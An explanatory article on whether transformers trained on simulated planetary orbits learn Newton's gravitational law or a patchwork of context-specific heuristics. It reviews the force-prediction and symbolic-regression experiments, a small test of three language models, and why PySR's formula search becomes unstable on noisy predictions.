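# Telling a single law in unfamiliar terms from a patchwork of context-specific rules in neural networks

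## What separates one unfamiliar law from a collection of special rules?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the function's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network applies, and the rule is hard to work out from the parameters. So a network can predict a physical system very well while the people who trained it don't know what rule produces the predictions.

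Suppose two networks predict familiar planetary orbits equally well. One applies a single correct law to every planet around every star, but in variables that no physicist uses. The other uses one trick for nearly circular orbits, another for slow, distant planets, and a few more for the rest. A formula extracted from either network would look strange. Yet the network with the single law should keep working in a new solar system, and a physicist might learn something from it, while the other could fail on any orbit that none of its tricks fits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) drew attention to this problem by training a network on simulated orbits and recovering a different formula for gravity from each sample of solar systems.

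*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a small example using Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One system fitted two free curves, longitude against date and latitude against date. The other had an ellipse built in and only needed to find its parameters. It found an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, against modern values of about 0.093 and 687. The free curves reproduce the recorded positions and even the planet's apparent backward loops, but they describe only Mars. For Venus, they would have to be trained again from the start, whereas the ellipse would need only new parameters. Freeborn put the ellipse in by hand, so the example doesn't show that a network would find one unaided.

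### Some machine-learning terms

A sequence model takes an ordered list and predicts the next item. For a planet, the list holds its positions at regular intervals. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, pose the task in this form:

(Xᵢ₊₁, Yᵢ₊₁) = f(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Xᵢ₋₁, Yᵢ₋₁, …, X₀, Y₀)

Here (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) is the planet's position at observation i, and f is the network. A transformer is a sequence model built around attention, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a weighted sum over the inputs, with another part of the network computing the weights. To predict the next position, a transformer can therefore put most of the weight on the last two observations, or on those from one orbit earlier.

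Pretraining is the first, large round of training. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Pre-training*, describe it as training on huge amounts of unlabelled data, with the correct answers taken from the data themselves. For orbits, the answer is the next position in the list. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on a new, usually small, task. It may adjust all the parameters or only some, and it may change the kind of output. Google gives the example of an image model fine-tuned to count birds. In the same way, a network that predicts positions can be fine-tuned to predict forces.

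R² is the usual score for such predictions:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

R² is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always guesses the mean. An R² of 0.9999 means that the typical error is 1% of the typical spread in the data, which can still be a large error if the spread is large. If coordinates typically lie 15 astronomical units (AU) from their mean, where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, the typical error is 0.15 AU, more than a third of the distance from Mercury to the Sun.

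Each layer of a running network produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, with the weights fitted so that the total matches a known quantity, such as the planet's distance from its star. If the match is good, the activations carry that quantity in a simple form. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) credits the standard set-up to Alain and Bengio, and adds that more flexible probes can recover more, but their results depend more on the probe. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the network uses the quantity. In *The Objective Decides* (2026), a probe recovered a pendulum's energy from a network with an R² of 1.00, yet interventions on that energy had almost no effect on the predicted next state (a score of −0.01, where 0 means no effect). When the training task depended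 on energy, the score was 0.97.

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits given numbers. It combines symbols such as +, ×, powers and sines, and keeps the short combinations that fit well. Given masses, distances and true forces, it should return Newton's law of gravitation. When run on a network's predicted forces instead, it returns a formula for the predictions, but the network may calculate them differently.

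### Kepler's laws and Newton's law

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1621.

1. Each planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, one of two special points on the ellipse's long axis. As a formula, r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos α). Here r is the planet's distance from the Sun; a is the semi-major axis, half the longest diameter of the ellipse; e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and nears 1 for a long, thin ellipse; and α is the angle at the Sun between the planet and its point of closest approach.
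2. The line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. So ½r² × dα/dt stays constant along the orbit, where dα/dt is the rate at which the angle grows, and the planet moves faster when it is closer in.
3. The ratio T²/a³ is the same for all planets of the Sun, where T is the time a planet takes to go round once. In years and AU the ratio is 1: Jupiter, at 5.20 AU, takes 11.86 years, and both 11.86² and 5.20³ come to about 141.

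Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, gives the force between any two bodies:

F = GMm / r²

M and m are the two masses, here the star's and the planet's, r is the distance between them, and G is the gravitational constant, 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻². Force equals mass times acceleration, so the planet's own mass m cancels, and what remains is an acceleration of GM/r² towards the star. With the star at the origin and the planet at (X, Y), this becomes

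d²X/dt² = −GM·X/r³ and d²Y/dt² = −GM·Y/r³, with r = √(X² + Y²)

where d²X/dt² is the acceleration in the X direction. Kepler's three laws all follow from these two equations, for a single planet much lighter than its star. The equations also explain Kepler's ratio, because T² = (4π²/GM) × a³.

In that last formula, GM may differ from one solar system to the next. A context is one system, dataset or condition in which a rule is applied, so here each solar system is a context. Around a star four times as heavy as the Sun, a planet at 1 AU completes an orbit in half a year instead of a year. Orbits are still ellipses, planets still sweep out equal areas in equal times, and gravity still follows the inverse-square law. Only GM has changed. A number like GM, which a law takes from the context, is a context constant.

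### The working definition

Vafa and colleagues supply most of the notation. They describe an account of how a domain works by a state map φ, which turns an input x into a state φ(x): the facts that fix what happens next. Data fit the account if every output y equals g(φ(x)) for some function g of the state. They count the masses as part of the state. Writing the numbers that stay fixed within a context separately, as a list θ, changes no prediction, and it makes plain what a law may vary between contexts. That gives the definition:

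A network has learned one law if its output in every context is y = g(φ(x), θ), where the state map φ and the function g stay the same and θ is a short list of constants that depend on the context. It has learned a patchwork of rules if g itself changes with the context.

For Newton's law, the input x is the list of the planet's positions so far. The map φ turns the latest positions into a position and a velocity. The list θ has one entry, GM, which the network must infer from x, for instance by multiplying an observed acceleration by r². The function g then computes the acceleration, updates the velocity and moves the planet forward by one time step. In a new solar system, φ and g stay the same and GM takes a new value.

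A heuristic is a rule that predicts well in some contexts and fails in others. Suppose we replace g with the heuristic "continue in a straight line at the current speed". With one observation a week, it misplaces Neptune by about 1,200 km per step, which is too small to affect a score noticeably on an orbit 4.5 billion km from the Sun. For Mercury, the same rule misses by about an eighth of the planet's distance from the Sun in a week. A designer could repair that with a second heuristic for fast planets, such as "copy the position from one full period ago", and a third for whatever the first two get wrong. Each addition raises the score, but g now depends on which kind of system the network is given. The designer could still write all these rules as a single function that first checks which case applies, which is why the definition requires a short θ.

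The difference matters for evidence as well as for prediction. Freeborn borrows a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, in which a hypothesis is unified if evidence for one part supports the others. If a network has learned one law, its success around a heavy star is some reason to expect success around a light one, whereas if it has learned a patchwork of rules, a good result on Neptune is no evidence that it will succeed on Mercury.

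The definition refers only to a network's outputs, so it doesn't cover how the network calculates them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows that networks with the same outputs can be very different inside. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the output for every possible input, and the two networks match on all of them. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and its parts correspond to sensible features of the image. The other came from ordinary training, and separate pieces inside it do the same job in different places. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured representation and the opposite a unified one, which *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) defines as holding each regularity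 once and reusing it. The working definition classifies both skull networks the same way, but their internal differences affect how they respond to changes. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the evolved network was far better at producing meaningful variations of its picture.

### The same law in another basis

A basis is the set of variables in which a rule is written. Positions on a plane have two common ones. Cartesian coordinates give a planet's place as (X, Y). Polar coordinates give it as (r, β), the distance from the star and the angle from the X axis. In polar coordinates Newton's two equations turn into

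d²r/dt² = r(dβ/dt)² − GM/r² and r² × dβ/dt = constant

which look nothing like the Cartesian pair. The second is Kepler's equal-areas law, which the Cartesian equations hide completely. Yet the predictions agree. Here is a planet at X = 3, Y = 4 (in AU), with accelerations in AU per year squared:

| Star's mass | Cartesian position | Polar position | Acceleration along X and Y | Acceleration towards the star |
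|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Sun | (3, 4) | (5, 53.1°) | −0.95, −1.26 | 1.58 |
| 2 Suns | (3, 4) | (5, 53.1°) | −1.89, −2.53 | 3.16 |

Doubling the star's mass doubles every acceleration in both bases, and the translation from (3, 4) to (5, 53.1°) is the same in both rows. In general, a translation map ψ is one fixed, reversible function from the old variables to the new. If we replace φ(x) with ψ(φ(x)), and g with a function that first undoes ψ and then applies g, every formula changes but every output stays the same, and no context gets special treatment. If a network's variables needed a new ψ for each solar system, a change of basis could not explain its odd formulas. Freeborn similarly counts links between a model and its target only if they are fixed at deployment rather than chosen afterwards to explain a success.

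A less obvious translation converts between Newton's variables and Kepler's. A planet's position and velocity in its orbital plane make four numbers. The size, eccentricity and orientation of its elliptical orbit, plus its place on that orbit, also make four. Either set determines the other, given GM (the gravitational constant times the star's mass). The translation takes GM as an input, but the function is the same for every star.

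A neural network can learn a single rule in unfamiliar terms. Freeborn trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. The training set held 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right while failing on the rest, and after much more training it became almost perfect on the rest too. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that a similar network turns each number into a rotation and combines the rotations. In the simplest version, turning a pointer 110/113 of a full turn and then another 5/113 leaves it exactly where a 2/113 turn would. This is an unusual way to add, but it is one rule for all pairs, and a fixed translation converts it back to ordinary remainders.

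### Accurate, coherent, correct

A network's rule can be accurate, coherent or correct, and people often confuse these properties. A rule is accurate if its predictions are close to the truth on the tested cases. It is coherent if a single φ and a single g produce the outputs in every context. It is correct if it matches, in some basis, the law that governs the domain, including in untested cases.

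A coherent rule can be false. Suppose a network applies a force that weakens as 1/r, as Kepler thought the Sun's push on the planets did, instead of 1/r². This rule has one φ, one g and one constant per star. But under a 1/r force, all planets on circular orbits move at the same speed, so their periods are proportional to their distances from the star. A network whose constant fits the Earth's orbit would predict a period of 5.2 years for Jupiter instead of the actual 11.86.

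A patchwork can also be accurate, and arithmetic in language models is the standard example. Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that transformers capable of basic sums used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a memorised table or the general method. These rules capture real patterns in arithmetic, and together they gave right answers to many problems, though they did not make up a general method for addition.

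Whether a law is correct depends on the domain. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu illustrates this with kinetic energy. Newton's formula, ½mv², is less than 1% out at a tenth of the speed of light but gives under a third of the true value at nine tenths. Kepler's laws hold for one light planet and one star but fail for three comparable masses that pull on one another. A network that predicted every planet's motion by continuing its ellipse would be coherent, and correct in the first case, even if it never computed a force.

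## What happened when a transformer trained on orbits was asked for the force law?

Newton's equations give both a planet's next position and the force on it, so a network that predicted positions by applying them should need only a little more training to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues (ICML 2025) based their experiment on this expectation. They trained a transformer on positions alone, fine-tuned it on a small number of known forces, and used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces it then predicted.

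### Pretraining on ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer only on simulated solar systems. For each one, they drew a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and between one and ten planets, each with a mass between a ten-millionth and a thousandth of a solar mass. Semi-major axes ran from 0.3 to 42 AU, and eccentricities followed a distribution that matches known planets around other stars, with a mean of about 0.22. Our own solar system fits inside these ranges. The simulator left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny next to the star's, so every planet moves on an exact Kepler ellipse.

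Each solar system became one list of 1,000 positions. The list gives every planet's position at the first moment, then at the second, and so on. Half the lists use one-week steps and half use six-month steps, and a marker at the start shows which. A system with ten planets fills its list after 100 moments, which is less than two years at weekly steps.

Language transformers choose each next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Vafa and colleagues used coordinate ranges as tokens instead. They divided each axis, from −50 to 50 AU, into 7,000 bins about 0.014 AU (roughly 2 million km) wide, and the network predicts a position by choosing one bin for X and one for Y. They also tried ordinary decimal coordinates, which worked less well. The training data contained ten million solar systems, with 1,000 positions each and two coordinates per position, for a total of 20 billion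 tokens. The transformer had 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model. Training took 25 passes through the data on eight graphics processors.

The network reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data. Vafa and colleagues also had it continue 200 held-out orbits, feeding each prediction back in as input, and compared it with two crude baselines. One always predicts the planet's average position, and the other repeats its previous position. The table gives mean squared errors for a network trained only on six-month steps, with 2 billion tokens from a million systems.

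| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 1.64 × 10⁻¹ | 1.49 × 10⁻¹ | 6.72 × 10⁻² |
| Previous position | 3.70 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.88 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.74 × 10⁻³ |
| Transformer | 1.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ |

The transformer's error one step ahead is about 3,600 times smaller than that of the better baseline. Another version of the paper has a different table, with transformer errors of 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ at one step and 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ at 100 steps. That 100-step error is a hundred times larger than the one above, but still about a thousand times smaller than the error from repeating the previous position.

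The paper gives no unit for these errors. The baselines make sense if the coordinates are divided by 50 AU, and in that case the transformer's typical error one step ahead is about 0.016 AU, or roughly one bin. The errors can't be in square AU, because guessing the average position on orbits of this size would give an error far larger than 0.16.

That precision is surprising given how the network stores the bins. For each bin it learns a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. These lists start out random, so before training nothing marks bin 3,000 as a neighbour of bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues downloaded the trained network and fitted a linear probe to predict each bin's coordinate from its embedding. The R² was about 0.86 for both X and Y. For 7,000 bins spread evenly over 100 AU, this means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. Liu and colleagues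 think this rules out any force law, because a network that can't place two points accurately can't work out the distance between them. They allow that the embeddings might hold the coordinates in some non-linear form. The small prediction errors suggest that the network does hold much finer information about position, in a form that a linear probe of the embeddings misses.

### Force vectors for the eight planets

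For the first force test, Vafa and colleagues used the planets of our solar system, each alone with the Sun. At every position, the network had to predict the force vector, an arrow that points at the Sun and whose length gives the strength of the pull. They rescaled the arrows so that the longest on each orbit had length 1, then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps on the true arrows at a random 1% of the positions. They tried several learning rates (how far the parameters move at each step), kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data, and used it to predict all the other arrows.

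The task is easy with Newton's law, because the list of positions contains everything the calculation needs. The rescaling removes both masses, and the length of the arrow becomes (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. Mercury's distance varies between 0.31 and 0.47 AU, so its arrow always points at the Sun and shrinks from 1 to about 0.43 on the way out, then grows back on the way in.

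The network still predicted the forces poorly, as Vafa and colleagues show in drawings of the orbits with the true force arrows beside the predicted ones. To check that 1% of the labels was enough, they ran an oracle, a comparison model that receives the true state. For each new position, their oracle finds the two labelled examples with the closest masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and bases its prediction on the forces in those examples. This nearest-neighbour method produced arrows that matched the true ones well, so the labels carried enough information for even a very simple learner that generalises from the Newtonian state.

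In a later, similar test, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained new transformers of about 109 million parameters and fine-tuned them on 25 labelled forces per orbit for the same eight planets, at both weekly and six-monthly steps. They measured direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. Their plain next-token network averaged 0.337, which would be an error of about 70 degrees if every prediction missed by the same angle.

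Christou and colleagues got better force arrows by changing the pretraining. They trained one network to predict each planet's movement relative to its star, with an extra objective that tied step-to-step changes in the network's activations to that movement. It averaged 0.544 and beat the plain network in 13 of the 16 combinations of planet and step length, although the extra objective used no force labels. The comparison uses one pretraining run per network. These networks also trained on 100,000 simulated systems instead of 10 million, and the plain one forecast orbits much less reliably than the network of Vafa and colleagues, so some of its trouble with forces may come from weaker pretraining.

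### Force magnitudes and the five formulas

The inaccurate arrows show that the network's predictions are wrong, but not what rule they follow. To look for a rule, Vafa and colleagues used a larger dataset and had the network predict only the force's magnitude, which is the length of the arrow. They dropped the direction because the force always points at the star, and they dropped the rescaling so that the force would again depend on the masses.

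The dataset had 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. Vafa and colleagues also moved two labelled moments from every test system into the training data. Without these labels the task would be impossible, because the force on a planet depends on its mass m, which can't be worked out from the planet's positions. The mass cancels out of the planet's motion, and the simulated planets don't pull on one another. One labelled force is enough, because F × r² equals GMm, which is constant along the whole orbit. Dividing GMm by r² at any other moment gives the force then.

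They also made the test easier by keeping, from the 1,000 test systems, only the 5,000 moments whose true states were most similar to states in the training data. They fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences and again kept the version with the lowest held-out error.

Next came the symbolic regression, which they ran with PySR, an open-source program by Miles Cranmer. Its inputs were the true masses m₁ and m₂ and the true distance r, and its target was the force that the network had predicted. The settings were as follows:

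- The program could combine quantities by addition and multiplication, and could apply sine, cosine, the exponential function and the inverse (1/x).
- A formula could have a size of at most 20, counting each variable, number and operation.
- A formula paid no penalty for a point where it came within 10⁻⁸ of the network's prediction. Beyond that, the penalty was the absolute difference.
- The program ran three times from random starts, with 100 iterations each, and they kept the formula with the best score.

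Newton's law fits easily within these limits. Written as m₁ × m₂ × inverse(r × r), it has a size of 8, or 10 with a constant in front.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the search five times, each time with a different random sample of 1,000 test points, and called each sample a galaxy. All the points came from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The law of gravity and the ranges of masses and distances were also the same, so the galaxies differed only in which points were sampled.

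| Sample | Formula for the force | Variables in it |
|---|---|---|
| True law | F ∝ m₁m₂ / r² | m₁, m₂, r |
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) | m₂, r |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) | m₁ |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) | m₁ |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁, r |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₂ |

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". None of the five formulas contains both masses, and only two contain the distance. In the formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5, the inner sine or cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the outer cosine lies between 0.54 and 1, and the largest force each formula can give is less than twice the smallest. The true force varies by a factor of about two billion across the simulated ranges of masses and distances.

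The other two formulas contain r but are wrong in different ways. The sine in galaxy 4's formula is negative at about half of all distances, but a magnitude can't be negative. Its constant, 8569.2, has no physical meaning, because a sine repeats every 2π and about 5.2 would give the same values. In galaxy 1's formula, the last factor increases with distance and decreases with m₂, which is the opposite of how the true force behaves.

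The oracle went through the same procedure, with the same data, held-out points and search. For all five galaxies, the regression on its predictions returned m₁m₂/r². So the search can find Newton's law when the predictions follow it closely enough, but the oracle's success doesn't show how much of the disagreement among the five formulas comes from the network and how much from the search.

The fine-tuning may also have changed what it was supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reran the orbital experiment and used a linear probe to read the force from the frozen network. They report correlations above 0.90 for readings from frozen networks, compared with about 0.05 for methods that retrain the network.

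### Two bodies of similar mass

In the main experiment, the star is at least 500 times as massive as its planets and barely moves. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network might do better in a more restricted setting. They pretrained another transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with both masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, for 10 passes through the data. They recorded positions relative to the centre of mass, the point around which both bodies orbit.

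In this setting, unlike the main one, both bodies move visibly, so their positions are enough to work out both masses, and with them the force, without any labels. The heavier body stays closer to the centre of mass, and the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses. Kepler's third law then gives their sum.

The results were still nearly identical to the earlier ones. Symbolic regression on the predicted magnitudes returned

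F ∝ m₁ × 1 / exp(r)

where exp(r) is the exponential function. The formula looks saner than the other five, since the force rises with one mass and falls with distance, but the other mass is missing and the fall is far too steep. Between 1 and 2 AU, the true force drops by a factor of 4 and the formula's by 2.7. Between 10 and 20 AU, the true force again drops by a factor of 4, while the formula's drops by about 22,000.

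### The same question for three language models

Large language models are trained on many texts about Newton's law, so they might do better than a network trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three models that were current in 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these proprietary models, so they put the examples in the prompt instead.

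The test used five simulated solar systems with 450 observations each. For each system, the prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, listed all 450 positions, and gave the true force magnitude at 10 of them, chosen at random. The model had to predict the other 440 magnitudes. The prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so the model had to recognise what they were.

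The published example takes little calculation if the model guesses an inverse-square law, under which the outcome times the squared distance is constant. At one labelled moment the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is 728.3, so the constant is 0.02118. At the last moment the planet is at (−20.28, −15.66) and the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing outcome is 0.02118 / 656.5, or about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The model could check its guess against the other nine labels.

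Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on the 2,250 predictions from each model gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude Sonnet 4. Vafa and colleagues note that these formulas are simpler than the transformer's, and suggest that the smaller number of solar systems may be the reason. That seems likely, because the force hardly changed over the whole list in two of the five systems but differed by more than a factor of ten between systems. With only five systems, a formula with one mass and no distance can account for much of the variation.

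Much stronger models have since replaced all three, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2026. The closest study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), placed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in invented or outdated systems of physics, such as one where force equals mass times velocity. It scored whether they could find the rules, state them, predict from them and review the result. The three models together passed 6 of 15 trials in the world with the altered force law, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's mechanics, and none of 15 in a harder invented world with four domains. This measures how well a model reasons under laws that contradict its training, which is a different task from finding gravity in a list of numbers. The 2026 models may do well at finding gravity.

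### One universal law or many

From the five formulas, Vafa and colleagues conclude that "the transformer extrapolates as if it constructs different laws for each sample" instead of one universal law. In the abstract, they write that the networks behave as if they develop task-specific heuristics that don't generalise. This behaviour fits the working definition of a patchwork.

The words "as if" limit the claim to behaviour. Vafa and colleagues observed what the network predicted after fine-tuning but didn't trace the calculations inside it. In their second behavioural test, the inductive bias probe, they likewise found little sign of Newtonian state. Their closing statement, more cautious than the abstract, is that such networks may be relying on descriptions of the state that are too coarse or needlessly complicated.

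The researchers don't rule out neural networks finding Newton's law. They cite work by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered it from orbital data with a network whose design already contained Newton's laws of motion, and they call this kind of built-in knowledge a promising way to improve models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an article about the study, lead author Keyon Vafa says the team asked whether AI had got from predictions to an understanding of the underlying system ("have they done it so far?"), not whether it ever could. He points out that Kepler's and Newton's models predicted orbits about equally well, but Newton's ideas carried over to new tasks. Here the new task was predicting forces, and Vafa thinks there is still a long way to go "even for something like basic mechanics".

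## Do five different formulas mean five different laws?

Symbolic regression could return a different formula for each of the five samples because the network uses a patchwork of rules, or because the formula search is unstable on poor data. Which explanation is better depends on how the samples differed and on what the formulas can describe.

### Five draws from one pool

Vafa and colleagues describe the samples in two ways. The caption to their table of formulas refers to a transformer "fine-tuned to different galaxy samples", which suggests five rounds of fine-tuning on different data. Their more detailed appendix describes one fine-tuned network and one test set.

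If the appendix is right, the network was the same fixed function throughout, so it predicted the same force for a given point in every draw. If the draws came from the 5,000 filtered test points, any two shared about 200 points. The network's predictions on those shared points were identical in both draws, yet the search returned unrelated formulas.

Suppose the network really had a patchwork, with one rule for light stars and another for heavy ones, and half the pool was of each kind. A random draw of 1,000 points would contain about 500 of each, give or take 14. All five searches would run on nearly the same mixture, so a stable search would return roughly the same compromise formula each time. Context-specific rules therefore don't by themselves make the formulas from random draws differ.

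Five different formulas can indirectly indicate different laws. If no short formula describes the predictions, many short formulas fit about equally badly, and small differences between draws determine which one fits best. But large random errors in the predictions would have the same effect, so the disagreement doesn't show which of the two caused it.

### What the five formulas can describe

The values of the formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 can vary by a factor of at most 1.85, while the true force can vary by a factor of about two billion. The similarity filter may have narrowed the range of distances in the test pool, but the planet's mass alone changes the force by a factor of up to 10,000.

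At least one of the five formulas hardly varies, whichever of m₁ and m₂ is the planet's mass. If it is m₁, then 2.19 × m₁ never exceeds 0.0022, and galaxy 2's formula equals 0.54030 for every planet. If it is m₂, then e^m₂ stays between 1 and 1.001, and galaxy 5's formula equals 0.858 for every planet.

Galaxy 1's formula rises steeply with distance. Its first factor fluctuates only between 0.45 and 2.45. If m₂ is the planet's mass, the second factor is almost exactly r, so it increases 140-fold across the simulated distances, while the true force falls about 20,000-fold.

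*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, recommends testing any formula from symbolic regression on held-out conditions and checking that it has consistent physical dimensions and behaves correctly in limiting cases. None of the five formulas passes the last two checks. The force should vanish as the planet's mass goes to zero and as the distance grows, but it does neither in any of the formulas. The formulas also take sines, cosines or exponentials of masses and distances, so their shape depends on the choice of units.

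The search fitted these formulas to the network's predictions, though, not to the true forces. If the predictions were nearly constant, the formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 would describe them well and would be three ways of writing a nearly constant value. If the predictions varied widely, those three formulas missed almost all of the variation. Either way, all five formulas are poor fits to gravity, not rival laws of it.

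### Why the search returns a formula anyway

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR's search as an evolutionary algorithm with several populations of candidate formulas. The program changes formulas at random, tends to select those that fit better, simplifies them and tunes their constants. Two runs with different random seeds can therefore follow different search paths.

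The last step, choosing one formula from the best of each size, adds a second source of instability. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) describes PySR's "best" rule. It discards every formula whose loss (total error) is more than 1.5 times the lowest loss, then picks the remaining formula with the highest score, which is the drop in the logarithm of the loss per unit of added size. Vafa and colleagues also chose by score.

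Suppose a constant has a loss of 1.00, formula A of size 5 has a loss of 0.90, and formula B of size 8 has a loss of 0.85. The scores are ln(1.00/0.90)/4 = 0.026 for A and ln(0.90/0.85)/3 = 0.019 for B, so A is selected. If another random draw raises A's loss to 0.93, the scores become 0.018 and 0.030, and B is selected. All of these formulas fit badly, and a 3% change in one loss changes which one is reported as the "law".

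Choosing by score can't select the constant itself, because the score measures improvement over a simpler formula and the constant has none. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, tested the effect of this. They generated data from y = 31 plus random noise, with 10, 100 or 1,000 points and four noise levels, and ran PySR with its default settings. There was no relationship to find, but PySR returned a more complex formula in all twelve cases. On data from a straight line, it found the line when the noise was low and overfitted heavily when it was high. The orbit study used a different loss and allowed sines and exponentials, but it also chose formulas by score. So if the network's force predictions had nothing to do with mass or distance, PySR would probably still have returned a formula for each galaxy.

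PySR is stable on some datasets. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) ran it repeatedly on five datasets. On two of them it recovered the same expression every time, while on others the size of the expression changed from run to run. In the orbit study, all five searches for the oracle returned m₁m₂/r², which also suggests that the search is stable on good data.

Other formula searches show the same dependence on data quality. In *NeuronSeek* (2025), ten runs of a genetic search produced nearly ten different formulas at the higher levels of measurement noise. Promoting a competing method, as that paper does, gives a reason to show this problem, but the pattern agrees with the other work. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that different expressions often reach similar accuracy on the same dataset but make their errors on different points.

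Several formulas from one search can be small variations on the same law. *VaSST* (2026) reports many formulas from one run on noiseless data generated by a gravitational formula with two masses and two distances. The top three look different and have almost equal errors (0.1995, 0.1995 and 0.2002), but all contain Gm₁m₂/r₂ − Gm₁m₂/r₁ with coefficients within 2% of 1, plus small extra terms. The five formulas from the transformer have no such expression in common, so they can't be small variations on one short law that the search nearly found.

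### How much noise hides a formula

Any error in the network's predictions adds noise to the data that the search fits. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, asked how much noise makes a true formula impossible to recover by any method. They generated data from known formulas, added random noise, and checked whether the true formula remained the most plausible one. They measured plausibility by description length, the amount of information needed to write down the formula and then the data given the formula. A longer formula is therefore more plausible only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the formula's own added length.

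For one formula, they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each noise level. The true formula ranked first on every dataset up to a noise level of about 0.6, but not on some datasets above that, and on virtually none above 2. At still higher noise, the top-ranked formulas were mostly trivial ones, such as a constant. In the middle range, two datasets with the same law and noise level could give different answers. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo add that near the limit of recovery, varied formulas can describe the same data about equally well while contradicting one another, and that this seems to be the normal situation for real data.

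Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also derive an approximate upper bound on the noise that a formula can survive:

s ≈ √( V × N / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N) )

Here V is the variance of the true values, N is the number of points, k is the number of constants in the true formula, and Δ is how much longer the true formula is than a trivial one, in units of information. Newton's law has one constant, so k = 1 and the second term disappears. If N = 1,000 and we guess that Δ is 10, the bound is √(1000/20), or about 7 times the spread of the true forces. Predictions that noisy would have a correlation of about 0.14 with the truth.

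An ideal method could therefore find Newton's law behind very bad predictions, as long as the errors were random. If the 0.05 that Internò and colleagues report for retrained networks applied here, the noise would be about 20 times the spread, and even an ideal method would need around 8,000 points instead of 1,000. But a network's errors may follow a pattern, and then the target is a function other than Newton's law.

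Practical searches fail with far less noise than the theoretical bound for the ideal method suggests. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) compares several programs on fourteen standard problems. Operon, an evolutionary search like PySR, solved 86.4% without noise and 5.0% with 10% noise on the target. At that noise level, two other programs solved none and the best solved 65.0%. PySR may do better or worse than these on predicted forces.

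### How the scoring could have produced noise

In fine-tuning, Vafa and colleagues kept the raw force magnitudes and selected the network with the lowest mean squared error. That error depends almost entirely on the strongest forces, so there is reason to expect noisy predictions for most planets.

For circular orbits drawn from the published ranges, the root-mean-square force is about 0.015 and the median force is about 0.000004, in units of solar masses, AU and years. A network with a typical error of 0.001 on every planet would have an R² of about 0.996, even though that error is more than 250 times the median force. Its prediction for a typical planet would be almost entirely error. The 0.001 error is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report the trained network's error on the magnitudes.

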